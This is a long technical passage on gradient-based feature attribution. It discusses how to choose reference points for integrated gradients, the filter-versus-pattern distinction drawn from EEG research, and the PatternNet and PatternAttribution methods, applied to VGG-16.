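So the cat shows a defect in gradient times input and in the zero-root version of deep Taylor decomposition, whose formulas fix the reference point at zero. It does not show a defect in integrated gradients when that method is treated as a function of a network, an input and a reference point, because the reference point can then be moved.

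The objection is weak in one respect, because affine scale invariance determines how a chosen reference point must move but not how to choose it. Cost sharing has an obvious starting point, since zero demand means that nobody uses the service, but a pixel value or temperature of zero is not an obvious starting point in the same way. The hot day in the example scores 15 when measured from 0 °C and 23.9 when measured from 0 °F. Kindermans and colleagues stressed that neither integrated gradients nor deep Taylor decomposition fixes its reference point in advance. Someone who receives only the second network has no earlier reference point to carry over. They will probably use the zero vector, which is the default in many implementations according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the cat will then appear in their explanation.

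Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a reference point as partly an advantage. If a bank has refused someone a loan, a reference point with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so the refusal is explained by things the applicant can change, such as a missing diploma. But they concede that choosing a reference point and interpreting its effects take extra thought, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

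### Normalising the data

Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising the data before computing the maps, in a way that counters the shift. Subtracting the average image counters any constant shift, because the average of the shifted data is the old average plus $m$. Both networks would then receive the same input values, and even gradient times input would give the same map for both.

But normalising in this way means choosing a reference point. After the subtraction, the zero vector represents the average image, so a method that measures from zero measures from that average. Tan's MNIST pixels, for instance, ran from −0.42 to 2.82, which makes zero a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. The "zero" and "black" reference points are therefore different images.

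*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example from tabular data, using a linear model with gender as one of its features. With a zero reference point, being male has a score of 0 under one coding of gender and −10 under the other. If the reference point is the average of the data, the score is the same under both codings.

Image classifiers often normalise inputs with one average per colour channel, as Stassin, Englebert and colleagues did in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. Recomputing these three averages would cancel a uniform shift but leave a checkerboard or a cat in place. Kindermans and colleagues also did not present normalisation as a general solution, since other transformations would need other corrections.

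### Averages, blurs and samples

A reference point that moves correctly with the input can still be a poor choice. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined integrated gradients on Inception V4, an image classifier for 1000 classes. They found that the method gives no attribution to pixels that match the reference point's colour, as in the earlier case of the black ball. In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference point is the zero vector, a patient with a blood sugar of 0 gets a score of 0 for that feature, even though it would be killing them.

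This blindness is partly intended, since a missing feature should not receive a score. But a fixed value chosen to represent "missing" is also a meaningful input to the model. Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives. The valid image farthest from the input avoids the blindness, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise can match the input by chance at some pixels.

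Averaging over many reference points reduces such accidents. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, does this for a distribution $D$:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

In practice, the method repeatedly draws a random reference point and a random position on the path, then computes the gradient there. If $D$ is the training data, a constant shift moves every reference point along with the input, so the method passes the cat test without further adjustment. In a linear model, it gives the same scores as using the average image as the reference point.

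The table compares these choices under the two kinds of shift. Kindermans and colleagues tested the first two rows, and the results in the other rows follow from the algebra.

| Reference point for integrated gradients | Uniform shift | Checkerboard or cat | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Fails | Fails | The meaning of zero depends on the coding |
| Darkest value at every pixel | Passes | Fails | Black parts of an object score zero |
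| Blurred copy of the input | Passes | Fails | Favours fine detail |
| Average training image | Passes | Passes | May resemble no real image |
| Training images, averaged over | Passes | Passes | Someone has to choose the images |

On the last row, Sturmfels and colleagues asked, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" There is evidence that the choice of images matters. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) report in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. They take reference points only from training images whose network outputs are similar to the input's, which they find by clustering those outputs. They base this choice on Srinivas and Fleuret's objection that integrated gradients can reverse the ranking of two features within a region where the model follows a single linear formula.

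If the reference point is in the same region as the input, the gradient is constant along the path, so distant regions do not influence the scores. But the scores still contain the factor $x_i - x'_i$. In the example with the formula $3x_1 + x_2$, their ratio is 3 to 1 only if the reference point is equally far from the input in both features. On ImageNet, the method beat other path methods with two classifiers, partly according to a measure that Yang and colleagues introduced in the same paper.

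### Symmetries of a single model

The constant shift is an unusual transformation in that it needs a second network. Many networks ignore certain changes to their input without any adjustment. A classifier of heart recordings, for example, may give the same answer when the whole signal moves a little later in time. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, built a test on such symmetries. If $\rho$ is a symmetry, so that $f(\rho x) = f(x)$ for every input, then a saliency map $e$ should satisfy

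$$e(\rho x) = \rho\, e(x).$$

An attribution map should move with the signal, a property called equivariance. Explanations that have no position in the input, such as a list of the most influential training examples, should not change when the signal moves. This is called invariance.

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how far real methods depart from this by averaging the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation over many symmetries. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. They tested shifts in time for heart recordings, shifts in position for pictures of clothing, and reorderings of atoms in molecules, points in 3D shapes and words in film reviews.

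The result again depended on the reference point. For symmetries that only rearrange the entries of the input, they proved that gradient-based methods are equivariant if the symmetry leaves the reference point unchanged, $\rho x' = x'$. Methods with random reference points, such as Gradient Shap, which is related to expected gradients, scored below 1. Their first guideline is therefore to use a reference point with the same symmetries as the model.

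This recommendation conflicts with the table above. Moving a black image sideways doesn't change it, so it suits a network whose output doesn't depend on position, but it fails under the checkerboard. The average MNIST digit, a blur in the middle of the frame, works under the checkerboard and the cat but not when moved sideways. The two requirements don't conflict within one network, because if a network absorbed a checkerboard in its biases, its output would depend on position. Which reference points are acceptable therefore depends on which transformations leave a particular network's output unchanged.

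Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a classifier designed to be nearly invariant to rotations and reflections. Its predictions stayed almost unchanged under these transformations throughout training, but its gradients lost their equivariance. A small departure from symmetry in the predictions can therefore accompany a large one in the gradient map, and the symmetries of most trained networks are only approximate.

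### Choosing a reference point in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently mostly stopped looking for one neutral input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts it as an advantage that an explicit reference point "states the question being asked". For a weather model, the candidates include the average for the date, a reference forecast and another run of the same forecast, and each corresponds to a different question.

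*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies this idea to microscope slides of tissue, where the classifier works on numerical summaries of small patches. Used as a reference, the zero vector may have an unintended meaning, the dataset average is skewed towards the more common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, the method therefore takes its reference patches from slides without one.

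A reference point specified by what it depicts largely escapes the 2017 criticism. "A slide without a tumour" refers to the same slides however the pixels are encoded, so it shifts with the data, whereas the image that the zero vector represents changes with the encoding. I think such a reference point is the best available answer to the hand-drawn cat, though it only helps where the user has a definite comparison in mind.

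Even with a sensible reference point, the path can be a problem. The points between two realistic weather states may not be possible weather, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the gradients there can be unrealistic too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about images. A straight line from the zero vector starts outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. A path from a blurred image can stay inside that range. The scores from both paths satisfy completeness, but they divide the total differently.

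Other proposals change how the averaging works. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for counting every reference point equally, however little it has to do with the input, and instead gives the points weights that depend on the input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its reference points from the line between an initial reference point and the input. This can make the scores more stable, but a feature with the same value in the initial reference point and the input has that value everywhere on the line, so it still scores zero.

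A different approach derives the reference point from the model's output. Tan searches for the input at which the predicted class probabilities are as even as possible. Since $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$, if $x$ has this property for the first network, $x + m$ has it for the second. The reference point can therefore move with any constant shift, even the non-uniform ones that Tan thought no reference point could handle. *FRInGe* (2026) also uses the model's predicted probabilities to define its reference, which avoids picking an input by rule of thumb.

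Experiments have not settled which reference point is best. Tan compared reference points by replacing the pixels with positive scores and measuring how much less certain the network became. His own reference point came first on a fully connected MNIST network, with an average of 0.321 against 0.272 for the zero vector. But the replacement values came from his reference point, which may have favoured it, and on a convolutional MNIST network it scored lower than the zero vector, at 0.511 against 0.531. Stassin and colleagues examined this dependence more widely by varying the replacement value in tests that delete or insert pixels. They used black, white and two kinds of random value, and found that the choice had a significant effect on the scores. Any such test needs a stand-in for a missing pixel, which is what the reference point is supposed to provide.

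## A two-number example in which the gradient misses the signal

A constant shift is the same in every image, so a network can cancel it with its biases. Interference that varies from image to image is harder to remove, because the network has to subtract it with its weights. The weights then depend on the interference as well as on what the network detects. The other 2017 critique starts from this fact. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers had been using classifier weights to draw conclusions about the brain.

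### Classifier weights and brain activity

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at dozens of electrodes on the scalp. From such recordings, a linear classifier can learn to tell whether a person is imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013; published in *NeuroImage* in 2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed that the electrodes with the largest weights may pick up little or none of the relevant brain activity. They contrast a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which only has to classify accurately, with surgery, where a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut in the wrong place.

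The simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second channel gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so they differ only in the first channel. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. Since the noise in the two channels tends to have opposite signs, adding twice the second channel to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the class label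 is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

### Turning weights into patterns

The weights are the filter, but the surgeon needs the pattern, which gives the strength of the signal in each channel. Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts one into the other. If $\hat{y} = w^T x$ is the model's output on centred data and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels, the pattern is

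$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{var}(\hat{y})} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, \hat{y}]}{\mathrm{var}(\hat{y})}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is the slope from regressing a channel on the output. They proved that $a$ is the only vector for which the remainder, $x - a\hat{y}$, is uncorrelated with the output. For the classifier with weights $(1, 2)$, the formula gives a pattern along $(1, 0)$, which correctly singles out the first channel.

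The formula also shows that the weights are safe to read directly only when the filter and pattern point the same way, which requires $\Sigma_x w$ to be a multiple of $w$. This holds, for instance, if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues remark that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They correlated each estimate with the true signal pattern. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44. Adding a penalty that keeps the weights small raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many of them to zero raised it to 0.65. But every set of weights still had large values in the upper right corner,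 where there was no signal. The converted patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

In a real EEG recording of a resting person, the single electrical source in the brain that best fit each map reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. The head spreads each source's signal smoothly over the scalp, so the patterns are physically plausible maps of brain activity, unlike the filters.

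However, patterns can be weak explanations of a model. For a model fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which can be computed without training a model. A pattern can also highlight a channel that the model ignores. Suppose a poor model of the heartbeat recording uses only the first channel, so $w = (1, 0)$ and its output is the signal plus the heartbeat. If the signal and heartbeat have equal variance, the pattern is $(1, 0.5)$. The second entry is nonzero because the second channel and the output both contain the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output shows up in the pattern, and advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Multiplying the pattern by the weights, as an attribution does, would remove the second channel's score in this case.

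### The 2016 workshop paper

Sven Dähne, one of Haufe's co-authors, also worked on the 2016 workshop paper that applied the argument to neural networks. In it, Kindermans and colleagues found it striking that explanations of neural networks relied mainly on the gradient, which brain-imaging researchers considered unsuitable for the purpose. They described the input of each neuron as

$$x = a y + D u + \varepsilon,$$

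where $y$ is the quantity the neuron detects, the columns of $D$ are the directions of the distractors, $u$ holds their strengths and $\varepsilon$ is unstructured noise. To recover $y$, the weights must satisfy $w^T a = 1$ and $w^T D = 0$. The second condition makes the weights perpendicular to every distractor, whatever the direction of the signal.

Each rule for propagating relevance then amounts to an assumption about the data. The z-rule treats the whole input as signal, and the $w^2$-rule treats the signal as lying along the weights. Kindermans and colleagues instead proposed estimating the signal direction by regressing each input on the neuron's output, which applies the brain-imaging formula to one neuron at a time.

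They tried the rules on MNIST digits with added normal noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The network had one hidden layer of 200 neurons. Without noise, the z-rule gave very crisp maps, partly because it gives black pixels a score of zero. Its maps deteriorated as the noise increased. The raw gradient maps had a noisy background at every noise level but changed little. A version of the $w^2$-rule gave positive scores to the entire image, while the regression-based rule concentrated its scores in the centre, where the digits differ. For a 4, both the raw gradient and the regression-based rule highlighted the gaps that would turn it into a 9 or an 8 if filled in.

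Kindermans and colleagues judged this preliminary test by eye. It also did not reproduce the heartbeat problem, because ordinary pixel noise has no structure that a network could subtract. The z-rule deteriorates instead because, like gradient times input, it copies the noise in each pixel into the map. Kindermans and colleagues ended the paper by calling for benchmark tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

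### The 2017 example

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans and colleagues reduced the argument to two input numbers:

$$x = y \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + e \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model has to recover $y$, which lies between −1 and 1. The distractor strength $e$ is normally distributed and independent of $y$. The data are the same as in the heartbeat example. One can also think of them as two neighbouring pixels, where $e$ is a change of lighting that brightens both and $y$ is an object visible only in the first.

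A linear model computes $w_1(y + e) + w_2 e$. This equals $y$ for every value of $e$ only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the only exact filter is $(1, -1)$. This filter is 45 degrees from the signal direction, $(1, 0)$, and its second weight applies to an input that contains only the distractor.

If the distractor changes direction, the filter has to follow, even though the signal stays where it was:

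| Distractor direction | Exact filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Changing the signal direction affects the filter much less. With the distractor along $(1, 1)$, moving the signal direction from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ changes the filter from $(1, -1)$ to $(2, -2)$, which is longer but on the same line. The weights alone are therefore not enough to determine the signal direction.

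The data do reveal it. Since $y$ and $e$ are independent, the covariance of the first input, $y + e$, with $y$ is the variance of $y$, and the covariance of the second input with $y$ is zero. Therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the same calculation gives $(1, 0)$ in every row of the table. It does require that the distractor be uncorrelated with $y$. If objects mostly appeared in bright light, the second pixel would covary with $y$ and get a score as well. Such lighting would no longer count as a distractor, since it would contain information about the target.

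With only two inputs, the distractor alone fixes the filter's direction. With more inputs, the signal also affects it. Suppose a third pixel also shows the object but not the lighting, so the signal lies along $(1, 0, 1)$ and the distractor along $(1, 1, 0)$. Any filter of the form $(c, -c, 1 - c)$ is now exact, including $(0, 0, 1)$, which avoids the distractor. The one with the smallest weights is $(1/3, -1/3, 2/3)$. It lies closer to the signal, at an angle of 30 degrees, but still gives weight to the second pixel. In general, the smallest exact filter points along the part of the signal direction that is perpendicular to all the distractors. In an image with thousands of pixels, the angle between filter and signal therefore depends on how many distractors there are and how much they overlap with the signal.

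### Four maps of one input

Let $y = 0.5$ and $e = 2$, so the input is $(2.5, 2)$ and the exact filter gives $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$. The table compares the maps for this input with those for the same object under different lighting, $e = -2$.

| Method | Input (2.5, 2) | Input (−1.5, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input (z-rule) | (2.5, −2) | (−1.5, 2) |
| Filter-based $w^2$-rule | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
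| Pattern-based attribution | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The gradient correctly describes the function $x_1 - x_2$, but it doesn't show that only the first input contains the object. Gradient times input changes with the lighting, although the output does not. Its scores are the correct attribution, $(0.5, 0)$, plus the distractor multiplied by the weights, $(2, -2)$. The two distractor terms cancel in the output, but the map shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues blamed such terms for the noisy look of heat maps based on the z-rule. The $w^2$-rule avoids them but splits the credit equally between the two inputs, even though only the first contains the object.

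The last three rows each add up to 0.5, so completeness doesn't distinguish them. They correspond to different root points in deep Taylor decomposition. The model's output is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so any such point can serve as a root point. The z-rule uses $(0, 0)$, and the $w^2$-rule uses the point nearest the input, $(2.25, 2.25)$. The pattern-based attribution uses the distractor, $(2, 2)$, and subtracting it from the input leaves the signal, $(0.5, 0)$. Choosing a root point therefore means estimating the distractor in each input.

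The remedies for the constant shift do not help here, because a fixed reference point can remove only what is common to all the images, and the distractor differs from one image to the next. If $y$ and $e$ both average zero, the average image is $(0, 0)$, and integrated gradients with that reference point gives $(2.5, -2)$ again. Using every training image as a reference point and averaging the results gives the same answer, since the model is linear.

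The map $(2.5, -2)$ can be defended because the second input lowered the model's output from 2.5 to 0.5. Whether a feature used only to cancel noise deserves credit is a separate dispute, which comes up again in tests on synthetic data.

### When the filter approaches the signal

The example has no noise apart from the distractor, and adding some weakens the argument. Let $s$ stand for the variance of $e$, and add independent noise of variance $t$ to each input. The best linear filter is proportional to the inverse of the combined noise covariance matrix times the signal direction:

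$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} s + t & s \\ s & s + t \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} s + t \\ -s \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the second input now removes the distractor but adds that input's own noise, so the filter subtracts only a fraction of it. The pattern stays at $(1, 0)$ throughout.

| Distractor variance relative to noise variance, $s/t$ | Filter, with first weight set to 1 | Angle to the signal |
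|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, −0.91) | 42° |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 27° |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.09) | 5° |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° |

So the gradient is a good guide to the signal when the distractor is weak compared with the independent noise. Kindermans and colleagues discussed the case with no distractor, where the smallest weight vector that recovers $y$ points along the signal. They also noted that training with independent noise has the same effect as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A linear model trained with weight decay on noise-free data can therefore have a filter like those in the lower rows, but its output then contains part of the distractor.

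The size of the problem therefore depends on how much structured interference reaches the neurons of a real network. Correlations between neighbouring pixels in photographs make such interference plausible, but we cannot tell from the two-number example how strong it is.

### From a linear model to a deep network

Kindermans and colleagues argued that a method for explaining networks with millions of parameters should at least work for a linear model, the simplest network. This is a sound test of general claims, because one linear counterexample refutes the claim that a method shows the signal in any network. But the counterexample does not show how often the method fails in deep networks, and a method that passes the linear test may still fail in them.

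*Learning how to explain neural networks* gives two further reasons to expect the same problem in deep networks. First, successive layers make a network's response less dependent on irrelevant changes such as position or lighting, and cancelling a distractor does the same. Second, in measurements of individual neurons in the image classifier VGG-16, directions learned from data captured the signal better than the weights did.

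The mathematics does not carry over completely to ReLU networks, because the covariance formula needs one set of weights and many examples, while a ReLU network's local weights change from region to region. Haufe and colleagues expected a closed formula for non-linear models only in very special cases and suggested fitting a regression from the outputs back to the data instead. Kindermans and colleagues kept the linear formula by applying it to each neuron separately. This assumes that the separate signal estimates combine into a good explanation of the whole network.

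### Other explanations of noisy gradients

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps comes from the network or the attribution method. Distractors are one of several possible causes.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are useful for classification. They trained new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and others on only the pixels with the smallest. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the networks trained on the smallest-gradient pixels did better on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet.

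Distractors could produce this result. In the table row with the distractor along $(2, 1)$, the filter is $(1, -2)$, so the gradient is larger for the input that contains no information about $y$ on its own. But Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which distractors cannot be the cause. Each BlockMNIST image contains a digit, 0 or 1, and a fixed square figure, one above the other in random order. The networks' gradients highlighted the square, even though it does not overlap with the digit. Blanking it out left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were evidently not using it to cancel anything.

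Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, meaning the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients no longer highlighted the square. They also proved a version of the claim for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their theorem, the signal appears in one of several possible blocks of the input, and the gradient has the same size in all of those blocks. It is zero in blocks that only ever contain independent noise, as in the last row of the table for $s/t$.

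Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found that trained networks do not always ignore pure noise. They replaced a corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixel values and trained a convolutional network on the images. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient was still nonzero in the corner. They think irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs because the network never filters them out. This is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that detects edges on an object will also respond to random pixels.

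If a small change to the corner changes the score, a nonzero gradient there correctly describes the function. Kim and colleagues call these maps untruthful, but the maps mislead only a reader who takes them to show the signal.

Adversarially trained networks are an important test of all these accounts. Their training includes images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and their gradients look much cleaner than those of normally trained networks. Shah and colleagues found that these networks' gradients highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST and ranked pixels sensibly on all four standard datasets they used. They left open how this training suppresses leakage.

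Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, roughly a curved surface. If a network reacts less to small changes off this surface than to small changes along it, its gradients lie mostly along the surface. On CIFAR-10, moderate robustness training had this effect, and the gradients came to resemble those of a generative image model. Stronger training reduced both the resemblance and the accuracy.

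Requiring the gradient to lie along the data surface doesn't solve the two-number problem. Since $y$ and $e$ both vary, the data fill the whole plane, so $(1, -1)$ already lies along the data. Srinivas and colleagues therefore also divide each image's pixels into signal and distractor pixels. They argue that in a linear model, any input uncorrelated with the label gets a weight of zero, because a nonzero weight would only increase the error. The two-number example contradicts this. The second input is uncorrelated with $y$, but if $y$ and $e$ both have variance 1, ignoring it leaves a mean squared error of at least 0.5, while a weight of −1 reduces the error to zero. Their argument holds only if the irrelevant input is also uncorrelated with the other inputs.

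The two-number example may partly explain why robust networks have cleaner gradients. Penalising large gradients in a linear model amounts to weight decay, which turns the filter from $(1, -1)$ towards $(1, 0)$. The model becomes less sensitive to small changes and cancels less of the distractor, so its gradient looks more like the signal.

More recent work looks for the cause of the noise in the network's architecture and in differentiation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend at zero. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, smoother units gave gradients with less fine-grained variation. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) describes FORGrad, a method that traces the noise mainly to max-pooling and striding (moving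 a filter several pixels at a time) and removes it by filtering high frequencies out of the gradient. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) attributes the noise to differentiation itself, which amplifies rapid variation. The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega \cos(\omega x)$, so a component that oscillates faster has a larger derivative.

Distractors may contribute to the same fine-grained noise. A change of lighting affects neighbouring pixels alike, and a filter cancels it by giving them weights of opposite sign, so the map varies as rapidly as it can from pixel to pixel. The EEG filters of Haufe and colleagues also varied much more from electrode to electrode than the patterns did. But Mehrpanah and colleagues changed the noise without changing the training data, so distractors in the data cannot fully explain it. Smoothing cannot replace estimating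 the signal. The two-number model has the same gradient at every input, so SmoothGrad returns $(1, -1)$, and averaging the two neighbouring scores gives $(0, 0)$.

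## PatternNet and PatternAttribution on the VGG-16 image classifier

In a linear model, one covariance formula gives the pattern. An image classifier has many layers of neurons, each with its own mixture of signal and distractor. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans and colleagues estimated a separate pattern for every neuron and used these patterns in the backward pass. PatternNet replaces the weights with the patterns and produces a map of the signal. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the product of weights and patterns and produces a map of contributions to the output. Kindermans and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in May 2017 and presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2018.

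### Infinitely many signal estimators

A signal estimator is a rule $S$ that takes a neuron's input $x$ and returns the part of it judged to be signal, $\hat{s} = S(x)$. If training has taught the neuron to extract $y$ well, then

$$w^T x = y, \qquad w^T s = y, \qquad w^T d = 0.$$

These conditions don't determine the signal. For any vector $u$ with $w^T u \neq 0$, the estimate

$$\hat{s} = \frac{u}{w^T u}\, y$$

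satisfies $w^T \hat{s} = y$. Every direction $u$ therefore gives another valid rule for deep Taylor decomposition, with $x - \hat{s}$ as the root point.

Each of the older methods amounts to a choice of estimator. The z-rule uses $S(x) = x$, and the $w^2$-rule uses $u = w$. Kindermans and colleagues argue that DeConvNet and Guided Backprop also set $u = w$ implicitly. To compare these estimators, they needed a measure that does not require knowing the true signal.

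### Measuring what the estimate leaves behind

If an estimate contains all of the signal, the remainder $x - S(x)$ should be useless for predicting $y$. The measure $\rho$ expresses this as a correlation:

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \, \mathrm{corr}\big(w^T x,\; v^T (x - S(x))\big).$$

The vector $v$ is a linear readout of the remainder, and the best one comes from an ordinary least-squares regression of $y$ on the remainder. No linear readout can recover anything about $y$ if $\rho$ is 1, while some readout recovers it perfectly if $\rho$ is 0. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the correlation is also 0.5, so the remainder still accounts for the square of that, a quarter of the variance of $y$.

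In the two-number example, with input $(y + e, e)$ and filter $(1, -1)$, $\rho$ differs between estimators that all satisfy $w^T \hat{s} = y$. The values below are for $y$ and $e$ with equal variance.

| Direction $u$, scaled so that $w^T u = 1$ | Estimated signal | Remainder | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the pattern | $(y, 0)$ | $(e, e)$ | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.5), along the filter | $(0.5y, -0.5y)$ | $(e + 0.5y,\; e + 0.5y)$ | 0.55 |
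| (0, −1) | $(0, -y)$ | $(e + y,\; e + y)$ | 0.29 |
| (3, 2) | $(3y, 2y)$ | $(e - 2y,\; e - 2y)$ | 0.11 |

The remainder is zero for the z-rule's estimator, so the correlation is undefined. That may be why Kindermans and colleagues left this estimator out when they measured $\rho$ on a real network.

The measure $\rho$ detects signal left in the remainder but not distractor left in the estimate. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately bad estimator that returns the correct signal plus $m$ times the distractor. For $m = 10$ in the two-number example, the estimate is $(y + 10e,\; 10e)$, which is nearly all distractor. The remainder is $-9(e, e)$, which contains no information about $y$, so $\rho$ is a perfect 1. The paper proposes a corrected measure with a term for each error, and leaves others to apply it to existing estimators.

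### From zero covariance to the patterns

For $\rho$ to reach 1, the remainder must have zero covariance with $y$. Since covariance is linear, this means

$$\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = \mathrm{cov}[S(x), y].$$

Many estimators satisfy this equation, including the bad one above, so Kindermans and colleagues had to restrict the form of $S$. The simplest restriction is that the signal is a fixed vector times the output, $S(x) = a\, w^T x = a y$. Such an estimate changes only when $y$ does, so it cannot contain a distractor that varies independently. Substituting it gives $\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = a\, \mathrm{var}(y)$, and therefore

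$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)}.$$

This linear estimator is the brain-imaging formula of Haufe and colleagues, applied to one neuron.

ReLUs complicate matters. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so any distractor left in a negative sum does no harm. The weights only have to cancel the distractors in inputs that switch the neuron on, and those may differ from the distractors in other inputs. Kindermans and colleagues therefore used two patterns, $a_+$ for inputs that switch the neuron on and $a_-$ for the rest. In both cases, the estimated signal is the pattern multiplied by the neuron's sum, $w^T x$.

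They kept the second case, although the ReLU discards it, because otherwise the remainder would show whether the neuron had fired.

To find $a_+$, let $E_+$ and $E_-$ be averages over the inputs that switch the neuron on and off, and let $\pi_+$ be the proportion that switch it on. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = \pi_+ \big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big) + (1 - \pi_+)\big(E_-[xy] - E_-[x]\,E[y]\big).$$

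The covariance of the estimated signal with $y$ splits the same way. The two totals agree if each part agrees with its counterpart. For the active part, replacing $x$ by $a_+ w^T x$ on one side gives

$$E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y] = a_+\, w^T\big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big),$$

and so

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^T E_+[xy] - w^T E_+[x]\,E[y]}.$$

The formula for $a_-$ is the same with $E_-$ in place of $E_+$. The denominator is the numerator multiplied by $w^T$, which guarantees that $w^T a_+ = 1$. The unsubscripted $E[y]$ is the average over all inputs, active or not, which matters later when the inputs shift by a constant.

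### Two modified backward passes

Ordinary backpropagation gives input $i$ of a layer the sum of $w_{ij}\, g_j$ over the active neurons $j$ that it feeds, where $g_j$ is the value that has already reached neuron $j$. The two methods change only the factor in front:

$$\text{PatternNet:}\quad g_i = \sum_j a_{+,ij}\, g_j \qquad\qquad \text{PatternAttribution:}\quad g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{+,ij}\, g_j.$$

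Both methods handle ReLUs and max-pooling as the plain gradient does. Inactive neurons pass nothing back, so neither method needs $a_-$ to make a map. PatternAttribution starts from the chosen class's score and sets all other class scores to zero.

PatternAttribution is also a form of deep Taylor decomposition. Its root point is the estimated distractor, $x_0 = x - a_+ w^T x$. The general rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs according to $w \odot (x - x_0) / w^T x$. With this root point, $w^T x$ cancels, leaving $w \odot a_+$.

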